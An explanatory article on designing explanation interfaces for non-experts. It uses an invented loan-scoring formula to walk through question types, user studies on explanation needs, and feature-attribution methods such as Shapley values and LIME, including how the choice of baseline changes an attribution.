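# Explaining a model's output to non-experts: what an explanation interface should show

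## The questions an explanation can answer, and a loan decision to try them on

An explanation interface is the text, charts and controls that show a person why a computer model gave a particular output. Lenders, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and most people who need the explanations have no training in machine learning. Researchers call the wider field explainable AI, or XAI.

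A model is a procedure that turns pieces of information, called inputs or features, into a result, called the output, which may be a score, a category or a recommended dose. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the procedure, and anyone who can read the code can check which parts of it ran. In machine learning, a program derives the procedure from past examples, and the usual accuracy figures do not show whether that procedure is sensible. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) cites a system for dermatologists that had in effect learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer.

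Some models are simple enough to read directly. For others, developers add a "post hoc" explanation after the model is built. A second program measures how the model's output responds to its inputs and describes what mattered. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) note in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* that this description may be wrong because the second program is independent of the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output.

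### An invented loan model

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula, where income and debt are in thousands of euros:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years in current job − 0.80 × missed payments − 1.0

The model's output is "approve" at a score of 0 or more and "refuse" below that. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 20, two years in her job and one missed payment. Her score is

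2.0 − 2.0 + 0.4 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −1.4

and the bank refuses her.

The bank, the applicant and the numbers are invented, and real models are rarely this simple. Mohseni and colleagues describe the usual trade-off: people can follow a linear formula or a decision tree, but these do less well with very many inputs, while a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees, can predict much better but is far harder to follow. Because the whole formula is visible in this example, anyone can check a proposed explanation of the refusal against what actually happened, which is seldom possible in a real product.

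*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) separates a model's output from the decision a person makes with it and from the outcome that follows. In its example, a system recommends 30 mg of penicillin (the output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg (the decision), and the patient has less pain (the outcome). Our bank follows the model. If its staff could overrule the score, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the −1.4 might not fully explain the refusal.

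### Decision subjects and advice users

Two kinds of non-expert read explanations. A decision subject is the person a decision is about, such as a loan applicant, patient or defendant. An advice user, such as a loan officer, doctor or judge, makes that decision with the model's output as advice. "Non-expert" refers only to machine learning, and a doctor may know far more about the disease than the people who built the model. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) rate doctors and bankers high on subject knowledge and low on technical knowledge, and patients and customers low on both.

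The loan officer and the applicant want different things from an explanation. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) examined six scenarios, including a loan application, and asked what each party wanted. People who make a decision want to make it well, while those affected by it want to know the reason, sometimes out of curiosity but more often so that they can challenge or change the result. A loan officer who knows that a missed payment was the bank's own booking error needs to see that it counted, because that gives her grounds to depart from the score. The applicant needs to see the same entry to dispute it. If the entry is correct, the applicant will want to know what would get the loan next time, which is of little use to an officer deciding the current application.

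According to Chromik, advice users also need a general sense of what the model can and cannot do, in addition to explanations of single cases, while decision subjects may mainly want an explanation of their own case. This distinction is probably too simple. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people without technical knowledge ask about two systems that might affect them, and those who saw high risks wanted to know why an institution was deploying the system at all.

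Interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants learning the model well enough to game it, and the lender usually commissions the interface. Roles can also overlap or be hard to assign. A driver using a route planner is both advice user and decision subject. In the medical scenario, Tomsett and his co-authors could not agree on whether the doctor or the patient was making the decision. In the loan scenario, they observe that the employee who meets the customer may only pass on a decision that senior staff have already set as a rule. That employee has no advice to weigh and needs an explanation that can be repeated to the customer.

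### Six questions

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) treat an explanation as an answer to a question, so they describe users' needs by listing the questions users might ask. Most of these questions fall into six types.

| Type | Asked about the loan | An answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What was the output, and which inputs went into it? | A score of −1.4 and a refusal, from income, debt, years in the job and missed payments |
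| Why | Why did the model refuse her? | Her debt took 2.0 points off the score and the missed payment took off 0.8 |
| Why not | Why did it refuse her instead of approving her? | She was 1.4 points short; with a debt of €6,000 instead of €20,000 the output would have been an approval |
| What if | What if she had never missed a payment? | The score would have been −0.6, still a refusal |
| How to get another output | What could she do to get an approval next time? | Pay the debt down to €6,000, or stay seven more years in the job, if nothing else changes |
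| How it works in general | How does the model score anybody? | Income and years in the job raise the score, debt and missed payments lower it, and the line is at 0 |

"Why" and "why not" look like the same question here because the model has only two outputs. If the bank added a third, a smaller loan, "why a refusal and not the full loan?" and "why a refusal and not the smaller loan?" would have different answers, since the applicant missed the two loans by different margins. The literature calls the output the person expected or wanted instead the "foil." "Why not" is about the decision the bank has already made. The same arithmetic answers "how to get another output," but that question is about a future application, and the applicant's income or the bank's formula may have changed by then.

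The first five questions are about one case, and researchers call explanations that answer them local. The last question is about the model as a whole, and explanations that answer it are called global. Mohseni and colleagues say that local explanations are thought to be less overwhelming for novices.

Other lists are longer. Mohseni and colleagues include "what else", answered with similar cases that got the same output. Liao and colleagues have nine categories. One, "how to still be this", covers how far the inputs could move without changing the result (our applicant could bring her debt down to €7,000 and the model would still refuse her). Others cover the data behind the model and how well it performs. Performance may well matter most to a loan officer, but the five terms in the formula don't show how many of the people it approves go on to repay.

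### From expert systems to machine learning

Most of these questions are older than the models that now prompt them. In the early 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. As its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's first explanation feature was a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe had added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings the group realised that the same rule in English would give a physician at least a partial justification. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added a second one, HOW.

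MYCIN's WHY and HOW did not mean quite what "why" and "how" mean in the table above. MYCIN asked the physician questions, and WHY gave its reason for asking. If the physician used WHY when MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, it replied with the rule that, given what it had already established about the organism, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence for one family of bacteria. HOW showed the route to a conclusion, which is closer to what people now mean by a why answer. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, lists nine kinds of explanation that a system of this type should be able to give, including why it failed to reach a certain decision. MYCIN handled that by finding the rules that could have led to the decision and reporting what had blocked them.

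*Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) reviewed the systems that came after and concluded that a printed chain of rules helped the people who maintained the program but did little for everyone else. The chains were long and repetitive, and they followed the order in which the program stored its knowledge. Gilbert saw a deeper difficulty in negative questions. A success usually has one explanation, the deductions that led to it, but a failure has an indefinite number, nearly all of them irrelevant or contrived, so some standard of relevance has to pick out the few worth giving. The same problem arises with the loan model, because endless combinations of income, debt and years in the job would have brought the applicant to 0, and the formula does not favour any of them.

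*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, points out another gap in the rules. A system like MYCIN could show a rule's conditions but held no record of why the rule was correct. Nobody thought this a deficiency at the time, because getting a program to produce any readable explanation was achievement enough. The gap still exists. The loan formula, for example, shows that a missed payment subtracts 0.80 points, but not why it should subtract that much.

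MYCIN's developers later surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. But Gilbert found that people using a computer seldom asked for explanations, even in experiments where a hidden human played the computer's part. He thought they might not have learned to expect useful ones, and that people mostly ask when something has surprised them. The survey is much stronger evidence of what physicians demand before they accept a system than of what they would read on an ordinary working day.

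Around 2009, research on these questions turned to context-aware software, which acts on sensor data about a person's situation. Brian Lim and Anind Dey gave members of the public scenarios involving such software and sorted the questions people asked into types, including why, why not and what if. With Daniel Avrahami, they also tested experimentally which answers helped people understand a system. Liao and colleagues applied those types to machine learning. They added "how to be that" (the table's "how to get another output") and "how to still be this" because algorithms for answering them already existed.

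### Two research communities

Two groups of researchers work on explanations. One builds the algorithms that compute an explanation from a model, and tends to test them by calculation. The other, mostly in human-computer interaction, studies whether explanations help people understand the model better and trust it when they should. Mohseni and colleagues reviewed 226 papers and found that the disciplines pursue different goals and use different measures.

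The second group complains that the first makes explanations for people like itself, which *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) calls "expert-centric bias". There is some evidence for this. Schmude and colleagues cite a large survey about an automated financial adviser in which explanations from SHAP, one of the best-known algorithms, neither improved users' understanding nor helped them trust the system to the right degree. But user studies can mislead too. Chromik found that explanations can leave non-experts with an illusion of understanding, so a reader's satisfaction is weak evidence that the explanation was faithful, or even that the reader understood it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticises both groups more harshly, and treats the user-centred work as an attempt to reform a framework it considers fundamentally flawed.

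While that argument continues, product teams can use a table from Liao and colleagues, who interviewed 20 designers working on AI products at IBM. The table matches each explanation method to the questions it answers. Feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it moved the output, answers "why". A counterfactual explanation, which states changed inputs that would have produced a different output, chiefly answers "why not" and "how to get another output". A team that picks its explanation algorithm first is therefore also picking which questions get answered, and those may not be the questions its users have.

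Even this matching is disputed, since Mohseni and colleagues report that attribution is also commonly used to answer "why not". It can do so for the loan formula, where an applicant who learns that €20,000 of debt lowered the score by 2.0 points can work out that €14,000 less debt would have closed the 1.4-point gap. With several hundred decision trees, the same calculation can be wrong because the effect of reducing the debt can vary with the amount. An applicant who has only the attribution then still doesn't know what change would have been enough.

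## Finding out what people want to know

A team should collect people's questions before choosing an algorithm, because the algorithm determines which questions the interface can answer. The procedure has five steps: name the person and what they want the explanation for, collect their questions in realistic situations, sort the questions by type, match each type to a method that can answer it, and mark the questions that no method answers. Those questions need answers from elsewhere, such as the bank's records or staff.

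### The person and the purpose

An applicant refused a loan may want to check the bank's facts, decide whether to try another lender, or qualify in six months. Each goal calls for different information, so "a refused applicant" is too vague a description to design for. Liao and colleagues interviewed a designer at IBM who worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users needed the reason for a predicted delay because it determined what they did next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. Another designer, who worked on software for analysing natural resources, thought similar past cases would help its users more than a list of inputs because they already reasoned by analogy.

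In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) measured how people's purpose affects which explanations they want. For the study, called EUCA (End-User-Centered explainable AI), they recruited 32 people without technical knowledge through posters in places like libraries and community centres. Participants saw storyboards in which an AI estimated the price of their house, predicted their risk of diabetes, drove a car they might buy, or taught them to recognise birds for an exam. For each purpose, they picked and ranked the explanations they wanted from twelve types printed on cards, including a chart of input weights, a similar case, an if-then rule and the model's accuracy.

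When the purpose was to improve their own predicted result, they picked the counterfactual example in 18 of 22 cases and the performance card in 4. When it was to decide how far to trust the AI, they picked the performance card in 20 of 38 cases and the counterfactual example in 7. Feature attribution was the safest general choice because they picked it at least half the time for 8 of the 11 purposes.

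Participants were imagining a situation when they chose, and picking a card does not prove they understood it. Two could not tell a counterfactual example from a feature attribution, and seven found the decision tree hard to read. Even so, the differences are large enough that using one explanation screen for every purpose is hard to defend.

What people want to know also depends on when they are asked. According to the designers at IBM, users ask about the training data and the meaning of the output mostly when they start using a product, and ask why when a result surprises them. A loan applicant may never use the system regularly. She applies, is refused, and perhaps applies again a year later, so the bank should collect questions at each of those points.

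### Collecting the questions

Brian Lim and Anind Dey set a pattern for this step in 2009, with two experiments covering four context-aware applications. In the first, they asked people what they wanted to know and drew question types from the answers, including how certain the application was and how a user could control it. In the second, they showed people these types, asked which ones they would want, and checked whether receiving that information would satisfy them. Liao and colleagues draw on this work to warn that people who learn that a new kind of explanation exists may start wanting it. Recording what people ask for unprompted therefore measures something different from having them choose from a list.

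To build the question bank they published in 2020, Liao and her co-authors first reviewed the explanation methods then available and listed the questions those methods could answer. They then interviewed designers. Each designer recalled what users had asked about a product before going through cards showing the bank's questions.

The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which the bank covered 124. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 because they did not apply to AI products in general. They added the remaining 24 to the bank, including questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means, and other people's experience with the system.

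The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" at the top and repeatedly put performance at the bottom. They doubted that lay users could interpret an accuracy figure and worried that accuracy on test data would differ from what users experienced. They recalled only three "what if" or "how to get another output" questions, but few commercial products answered such questions, so users may not have known they could ask them.

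These findings are second-hand, because designers reported what users wanted. The designers all worked for one company, and most of their products supported professional work. The low rank of performance seems to reflect the designers' view, because most of the laypeople in the EUCA interviews said they needed to know the model's performance before trusting it. The bank has nevertheless become a standard tool, and *SimXAI* (2026) still uses its categories to write the questions for a user study. But *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) cites an earlier application in which some of the bank's questions were hard to tell apart, which left it unclear how well they captured end users' needs.

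Schmude and colleagues gave the question bank to people whom such systems might affect. Twelve participants, mostly job-seekers and employment counsellors, heard about an algorithm that scores Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work. Another twelve, mostly retirees and care workers, heard about a wristband that detects falls. Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system. They could question a researcher for fifteen minutes without help and for another fifteen with a shortened version of the question bank.

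They asked 388 questions. Nearly half, 187, were about the system itself: which inputs it used, what it could do and what mistakes it made. Another 89 were about using it, 69 about the background to its introduction, and 43 about data. Participants asked about inputs, errors and limitations without prompting, but most of the data questions, and all those about the reliability of predictions, came only after they had read the bank. They also asked 14 questions about what the bank's terms meant. One job-seeker didn't understand what it meant to "train" a system on data and thought the data was simply an input.

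A team that starts with the question bank therefore cannot tell which questions its users already had. It also cannot reuse the results from another product, because questions vary by product. Of the 31 questions about inputs, 28 were about the job-seeker algorithm, while 30 of the 31 questions about operating the system were about the wristband, including whether you can shower with it.

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), people rated questions by how important it was for a robot to be able to answer them. They gave high ratings to questions about problems the robot might run into and about how it knows things, and comparatively low ratings to "why" questions, although no category fell below 3.5 out of 5. This is nearly the reverse of the IBM designers' ranking. The two rankings may be compatible, since people tend to ask "why" after a surprise, and people rating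 questions in advance have not been surprised yet.

In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), 13 participants read twelve use cases, which are step-by-step descriptions of how a person uses a piece of software, and marked the steps where they would need an explanation. The researchers identified 153 needs, which varied in number and kind between systems. The method works well for drafting a list of needs, and a team can use it before it has a prototype. But it is poor for estimating how often users will ask for explanations, because people asked to find needs will find some. Gilbert observed that computer users seldom ask for explanations, which suggests that many of the 153 needs would never come up in use.

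For the loan model, the bank could show past applicants a mock refusal with the figures from the example and ask what they would want to know, before mentioning any kind of explanation. A second version might wrongly list a missed payment, and a third might go to someone who had expected an approval. The bank would introduce cards or a question bank only after this, and would record those answers separately. Loan officers need their own sessions because they make a different decision.

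### Matching questions to methods

Questions need careful sorting because two that look alike can require different answers. Schmude and colleagues compare a participant who asked for the sample size of the training data with one who assumed it was large enough. The first needs a number, while the second needs to know what the sample should be large enough for. The follow-up question "What would you do with the answer?" usually clarifies what a person needs, and it is worth asking in every session.

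For the next step, a team can use the table by Liao and colleagues. Its main rows look like this for the loan model, though some methods answer some of these questions only in certain cases:

| Method | What the applicant would see | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the whole model | Each missed payment costs 0.80 points, each €1,000 of debt costs 0.10 | How it works in general |
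| Feature attribution | Debt took off 2.0 points, the missed payment 0.8 | Why |
| A rule that covers her case | The model refuses anyone whose debt is at least half their income and who has under five years in the job | Why; how far inputs can move without changing the result |
| A curve for one input | A line showing her score as debt varies, reaching 0 at €6,000 | What if; how to get another output; how far inputs can move |
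| Counterfactual explanation | With a debt of €6,000 the output would have been an approval | Why; why not; how to get another output |
| A similar case with the same output | Another applicant with nearly the same figures, also refused | Why; how far inputs can move |

The team has to match users' questions to explanation techniques because, as *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* points out, people express uncertainty in ordinary language and may well not know which technique would resolve it. A menu offering "feature attribution" and "counterfactual" still leaves that choice to them.

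The table also records what a method can answer in principle. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) object in *EUCA* that the table's creators gave no evidence, such as a user study, that people get their answers from the methods it recommends. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) have since examined part of this in *Explanation Navigator* by studying what happens when the question and method do not match.

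They interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning but had all applied for a credit card. The participants saw a model's score of 31 for an applicant who wanted a higher credit limit, and three explanations of it, one at a time: an attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves for single inputs. With each explanation, they tried to answer four questions: which inputs mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what would bring the score to 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four.

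Participants mostly read correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't answer their question, they rarely noticed and worked out an answer from their own assumptions. Seven of the nine assumed the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four used the attribution to decide whether an input should go up or down, and one of them reasoned that inputs with negative contributions must be too low and should be raised. If our applicant reasoned this way, she would borrow more, because debt has the largest negative number on her list.

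Showing all three explanations together did not reliably fix this, because participants tended to settle on a favourite and read the others as confirming it. In an online study with 316 people, Xuan and her co-authors had more success with a chat interface that told users when an explanation could not answer their question, explained why, and offered one that could. Nine interviews are too few to show how common the mistakes are, but they show that people can draw a wrong answer from a correct explanation when they apply it to a question it wasn't meant to answer. A requirements table should therefore record what each answer leaves unanswered, so that the interface can tell users.

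### Reasons for one output, or more than that

Researchers who build explanation algorithms mostly define an explanation as the reasons for an output. Many of the questions in these studies fall outside that definition, such as what data the model was trained on, how often it is wrong, why an institution wants to use it and who is responsible. The first disagreement between the two research communities is over whether an explanation interface has to answer these questions.

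Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, built an interface that described a model's training data and left out individual outputs. It presented questions and answers under five headings: how the developers had collected the data, which groups of people were in it, what it was suitable for, what problems it had, and general information. After trying out an early version on 17 people, they showed 27 others explanations for four invented systems, which recommended bail decisions, recognised facial expressions, recommended university admissions and recognised speakers. In the bail and facial expression explanations, they deliberately included warning signs such as small samples and unbalanced demographics.

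Participants rated the systems with warning signs lower on both trust and fairness. The median trust rating was 26.5 for these systems and 31 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42, and the fairness ratings were 17.5 and 22.5, on a scale from 4 to 28. The ten participants with no background in computing or engineering did not differ significantly from the machine learning experts. Eighteen of the 27 participants named the demographic breakdown as the most influential part. Most saw no need for this kind of information in low-stakes products like video recommendations.

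The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that explanations helped anyone judge the systems better. It does show that non-experts can use facts about training data to tell a doubtful system from a sounder one, at least when the faults are as plain as these. In the earlier round, two machine learning experts had feared that lay readers would not understand the information, and one of them thought a list of known problems would lead people to complain whether or not the system was fair. Banks may well share that second worry, but it concerns their own convenience.

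In 2021, Upol Ehsan and colleagues looked further beyond the model with an idea they call social transparency, which *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) summarises. The interface shows an output with a record of who did what with it, when and why. In their sales example, an AI suggests a price, and the seller also sees how colleagues dealt with such suggestions. A loan officer might see that a colleague overrode a refusal in March because the missed payment was the bank's own booking error. This requires neither changing the model nor being able to interpret it. It suits advice users better than decision subjects, since a bank can't show an applicant what happened to other customers. It could also spread a colleague's bad habits.

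The evidence that people want this information is uneven. In the study by Schmude and colleagues, participants asked 18 questions about the intention behind a system and 9 about whether introducing it was right, and some wanted to know how to correct a mistake or whether they could appeal. But they were voting on whether to adopt the system, which invites questions about purpose. Someone who has just been refused a loan may care less about why the bank uses scoring. Only 4 of the study's 388 questions were about who was responsible. Anik and Bunt removed the entries on who had created and funded the dataset because participants in their first round understood them but found them of little use. The case for showing errors and limitations is much stronger. Schmude and colleagues' participants asked 51 questions about errors, limitations and reliability, spread evenly over both systems.

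There are two good arguments for the narrow definition. The first is that anyone with access to the model can check a statement about one output, but no one can compute a bank's motives from its formula. Schmude and his co-authors concede that an institution's real purpose is often not public, and that describing it means interpreting values. The second is feasibility. In *EUCA*, Jin and colleagues argue that collecting needs without regard to what AI can do leads to designs nobody can build. They cite a clinical decision-support project whose designers worked only from users' requirements and produced something technically unachievable. Designers and users may know too little about the technology, or the data to train the imagined model may not exist. Their remedy is the EUCA cards, each of which stands for something an existing algorithm or a plain description can supply.

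The objection applies only to some questions. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (2025) found that people using an online tool to predict the success of fertility treatment asked whether the prediction was valid given their own medical condition, including matters the model had no input for. No calculation on the model's inputs can answer questions about those matters. But a bank needs only one sentence to tell an applicant which department is responsible for the score. The designers of the EUCA cards don't defend the narrow definition either, since the cards include the dataset and the model's performance.

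Cards based on existing techniques narrow the choice in advance, a fault Jin and colleagues also find in the question bank, though participants in the EUCA study could sketch their own cards. The study asked people what they needed before showing them any cards, much as Schmude and his co-authors held back the question bank. A team that works in this order learns what people want as well as what it can build. Questions the team cannot answer should stay on the list, because any interface can display "the model has no information about this".

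### Requirements for the refused applicant

The table below applies the procedure to the applicant with a score of −1.4, who wants to check the decision and to get the loan later. Her questions are invented, but each is of a type that came up in the studies. A real bank would use its own applicants' questions and note how many people asked each one unprompted. It might also have to answer some questions whether or not applicants asked them. In the United States, for instance, a creditor must state the principal reasons for a refusal, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains. "Written by staff" means that no explanation algorithm produces the answer, and "gap" marks something the bank cannot currently answer.

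| Her question | Type | What the interface should show | Source of the answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me? | Why | Debt took 2.0 points off the score and the missed payment 0.8 | Feature attribution | Which changes would be enough |
| What do you have on file about me? | What | Income €40,000, debt €20,000, two years in the job, one missed payment and its date | The bank's records | Whether the entries are correct |
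| I have a steady job. Why wasn't that enough? | Why not | Two years in the job added 0.4 points; with nine years the output would have been an approval | Attribution and counterfactual explanation | Other changes that would also have been enough |
| What if I pay off half the debt? | What if | A score of −0.4, still a refusal | A new run of the model | Whether her other figures will stay the same |
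| How do I get the loan next time? | How to get another output | A debt of €6,000, if nothing else changes | Counterfactual explanation, limited to inputs she can change | Whether she can afford it, and whether the bank will still use this formula |
| How often is the model wrong? | Performance | The share of approved applicants who failed to repay | The bank's repayment records | Gap: how many refused applicants would have repaid, since the bank never lent to them |
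| Were people like me in the data? | Training data | A breakdown of the past applicants behind the model | Written by staff, from the developers' records | Whether the model works equally well for her group |
| I was on parental leave last year. Does the model allow for that? | Outside the inputs | A statement that the model has no input for leave | Written by staff | Gap: how reliable the score is for someone in her position |
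| Why do you use a model for this? | Purpose | The bank's reason, in a sentence or two | Written by staff | Whether that is the whole reason |
| Who is responsible, and who can look at this again? | Responsibility and contesting | A named department and how to reach it | Written by staff | Whether a review would change the result |

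## Answering why: which inputs counted

An interface can explain why a model produced an output by showing a rule that the case satisfied or a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. If a model refuses an application, both explanations can be accurate and still give the applicant different ideas of what happened.

### Reporting a rule

Suppose the bank used a decision tree instead of its formula. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, where each result leads to another test or to an output. The applicant might be refused after two tests, the first checking for at least one missed payment and the second for a debt above €15,000. Her path through the tree is the explanation: "We refused the loan because you have missed a payment and owe more than €15,000." This explanation is completely faithful if the tree is the model.

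Rules can also explain models that are not trees. One example is the rule given earlier for the loan formula, a debt of at least half the income and under five years in the job. A program called Anchors finds short rules like this by randomly altering a case many times and looking for conditions under which the output almost always stays the same.

A rule like this gives conditions that are enough for a refusal, but it may leave out inputs that counted. The missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 0.8 points, but the rule omits it because the bank would have refused her even without it. The bank may also refuse an applicant who no longer meets the rule's conditions. If she stays in her job for three more years, she no longer meets the second condition, but with her other figures unchanged she scores −0.8 and the bank refuses her again.

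Rules can also vary between similar people. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates methods for stability, meaning whether similar cases get similar explanations. Decision trees and Anchors got 1 out of 5, while SHAP, the attribution method described below, got 4. These scores are a rough ranking at best, because the researchers based them on the literature and reached them by revising a first draft from ChatGPT. The decision tree score also concerns trees that imitate another model. When the tree is the bank's actual model, two similar applicants may still get different explanations, but that is because the model treated them differently.

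### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Feature attribution gives each input a positive or negative number, its contribution relative to a baseline, which is a reference case such as the average applicant. The best-known way to calculate contributions comes from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. For a model, the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

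The calculation starts with the baseline case and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. The change from switching one input can depend on which others have already switched, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order. For input i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

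where d is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not contain i. |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have their baseline values. The second bracket is therefore the change from switching input i once the inputs in S have switched. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

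Take an average applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 12, five years in the job and 0.5 missed payments, whose score is 0.9. If debt switches first, from 12 to 20, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If income has already switched, the score falls from 0.4 to −0.4. The change is −0.8 both times, and it would be −0.8 in any other order because the debt term in the formula doesn't depend on the other inputs. Averaging therefore changes nothing, and the Shapley value for a linear formula is simply

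contribution = weight × (applicant's value − baseline value)

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the same result using each input's average as the baseline. The applicant's contributions are −0.5 for income, −0.8 for debt, −0.6 for years in the job and −0.4 for missed payments. They add up to −2.3, the change from 0.9 to −1.4.

Averaging over the orders matters when inputs interact. Suppose the bank took off another point from anyone who has at least one missed payment and a debt above €15,000. The average applicant meets neither condition, so whichever of the two inputs is switched second triggers the penalty. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets half the penalty. Debt's contribution becomes −1.3 and that of missed payments −0.9. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but it comes from the averaging, not from the model.

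The Shapley value is popular because it is the only division that meets four conditions: the contributions add up to the whole difference, an input that never affects the output gets zero, two interchangeable inputs get the same amount, and an input's contribution to the sum of two models is the sum of its contributions to each. Exact calculation takes 16 runs of the model for four inputs, and each extra input doubles the number, so it is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, gets around this by sampling some of the combinations or by using shortcuts for particular models, including an exact one for decision trees.

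### What LIME does differently

LIME fits a simple model around one case. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the original model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to her actual data. It presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

In its simplest form, LIME applied to the loan model would recover the bank's own weights: −0.10 for each €1,000 of debt, −0.80 for each missed payment, and so on. These numbers measure how the score changes near the applicant, whereas Shapley values explain the difference between her score and someone else's. LIME's numbers also don't necessarily add up to any particular total. With a more complicated model, the result depends on which copies the program draws and how wide a range around the applicant it covers. Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME 1 out of 5 for stability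 because its random copies make the explanation vary.

### The baseline changes the answer

A refused applicant may care more about the people who got the loan than about the average applicant. Suppose the average approved applicant has an income of 58, a debt of 10, five years in the job and no missed payments, which gives a score of 1.9. The table shows how the explanation changes with the baseline. It includes a baseline of zero for every input, which was the unstated baseline in the earlier tables.

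| Input | Her value | Against zero for every input | Against the average applicant | Against the average approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | +2.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Debt | 20 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Years in current job | 2 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Baseline score | | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Her score | | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

All three columns are correct. Years in the job is the second-largest reason for the refusal when the baseline is the average applicant, and the smallest when it is the average approved applicant. With a baseline of zero, it isn't a reason for refusal, and income counts most in the applicant's favor. A bank that gives its two main reasons would name debt and years in the job using the first baseline, and debt and income using the second.

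Reversals like this also occur with other attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite work on Integrated Gradients, a method used mainly for neural networks, in which changing from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign for most inputs. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes the more general point that one output can have many Shapley values, despite the proof that only one division meets the four conditions. The proof applies only after someone has decided what to compare the case with and what counts as an input being absent.

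No baseline is neutral. Zero is convenient, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can give counterintuitive results because zero often has an arbitrary meaning. In a loan model, for example, an applicant with zero income and zero years in a job is unrealistic. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers the model's average output to its output for a single chosen case, which can also be arbitrary. The average is a sensible default for a loan officer who wants to know what is unusual about an application. For the applicant, the average approved applicant seems a better baseline because she is asking why she is not in that group, but this is a judgement about her question, not a result from a user study.

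The interface must therefore name its baseline beside the numbers. Instead of "Your debt lowered your score by 1.0 points," which is incomplete, it should show "Compared with the average applicant we approved, your debt lowered your score by 1.0 points," which the applicant can understand and check. Sarpong and Commey include the baseline in their ten-item checklist for research papers that report attributions. They consider it correct for an explanation to change with the baseline, but wrong to omit the baseline or present one version as the only possible answer.

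### What people wrongly read into a correct answer

Even when the baseline is named, people can mistake a contribution for advice. Paying debt down to the average approved level of €10,000 would bring the applicant's score only to −0.4, still a refusal, even though debt has the largest negative number in the last column. A counterfactual explanation is meant to find a change large enough for approval. In the credit-card interviews by Xuan and colleagues, three of the nine participants used the signs of the contributions to decide what the applicant should change.

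Another mistake is to treat a contribution as the effect of one more unit. Debt's contribution may be −1.0, but another €1,000 of debt would lower the score by only 0.10. People may also mistake a contribution for a cause in the world. The number describes only the model, so it doesn't show that a short time in a job makes people fail to repay.

A contribution also describes only one applicant's result, so it is not a general rule about the model. Missed payments rank last for this applicant when the bank compares her with the average applicant, but their contribution would be −2.0 for someone with three missed payments and +0.4 for someone with none.

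In the online part of the same study, Xuan and colleagues measured how often people make such mistakes. They showed 158 people a chart of attributions for a credit-limit decision, then asked ten questions about two new applicants. Four questions were about what the chart showed. The other six were about the effect of raising an input, what to change to reach a given score, and whether an input mattered most for everybody. The right answer to those six was always the option "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had seen only the chart and a short note about it answered 67.6% of the questions about what it showed correctly, but only 28.7% of the other six.

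Other participants practised with the chatbot before the test, though nobody had it during the test. They recognised 49.7% if the chatbot had only pointed out the chart's limits, and 65.7% if it had also offered a suitable second explanation. Their scores on the chart's contents also rose, to about 80%, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell". But each had to ask the chatbot at least five questions for each of two practice applicants, which is more effort than most people will make over a refusal letter.

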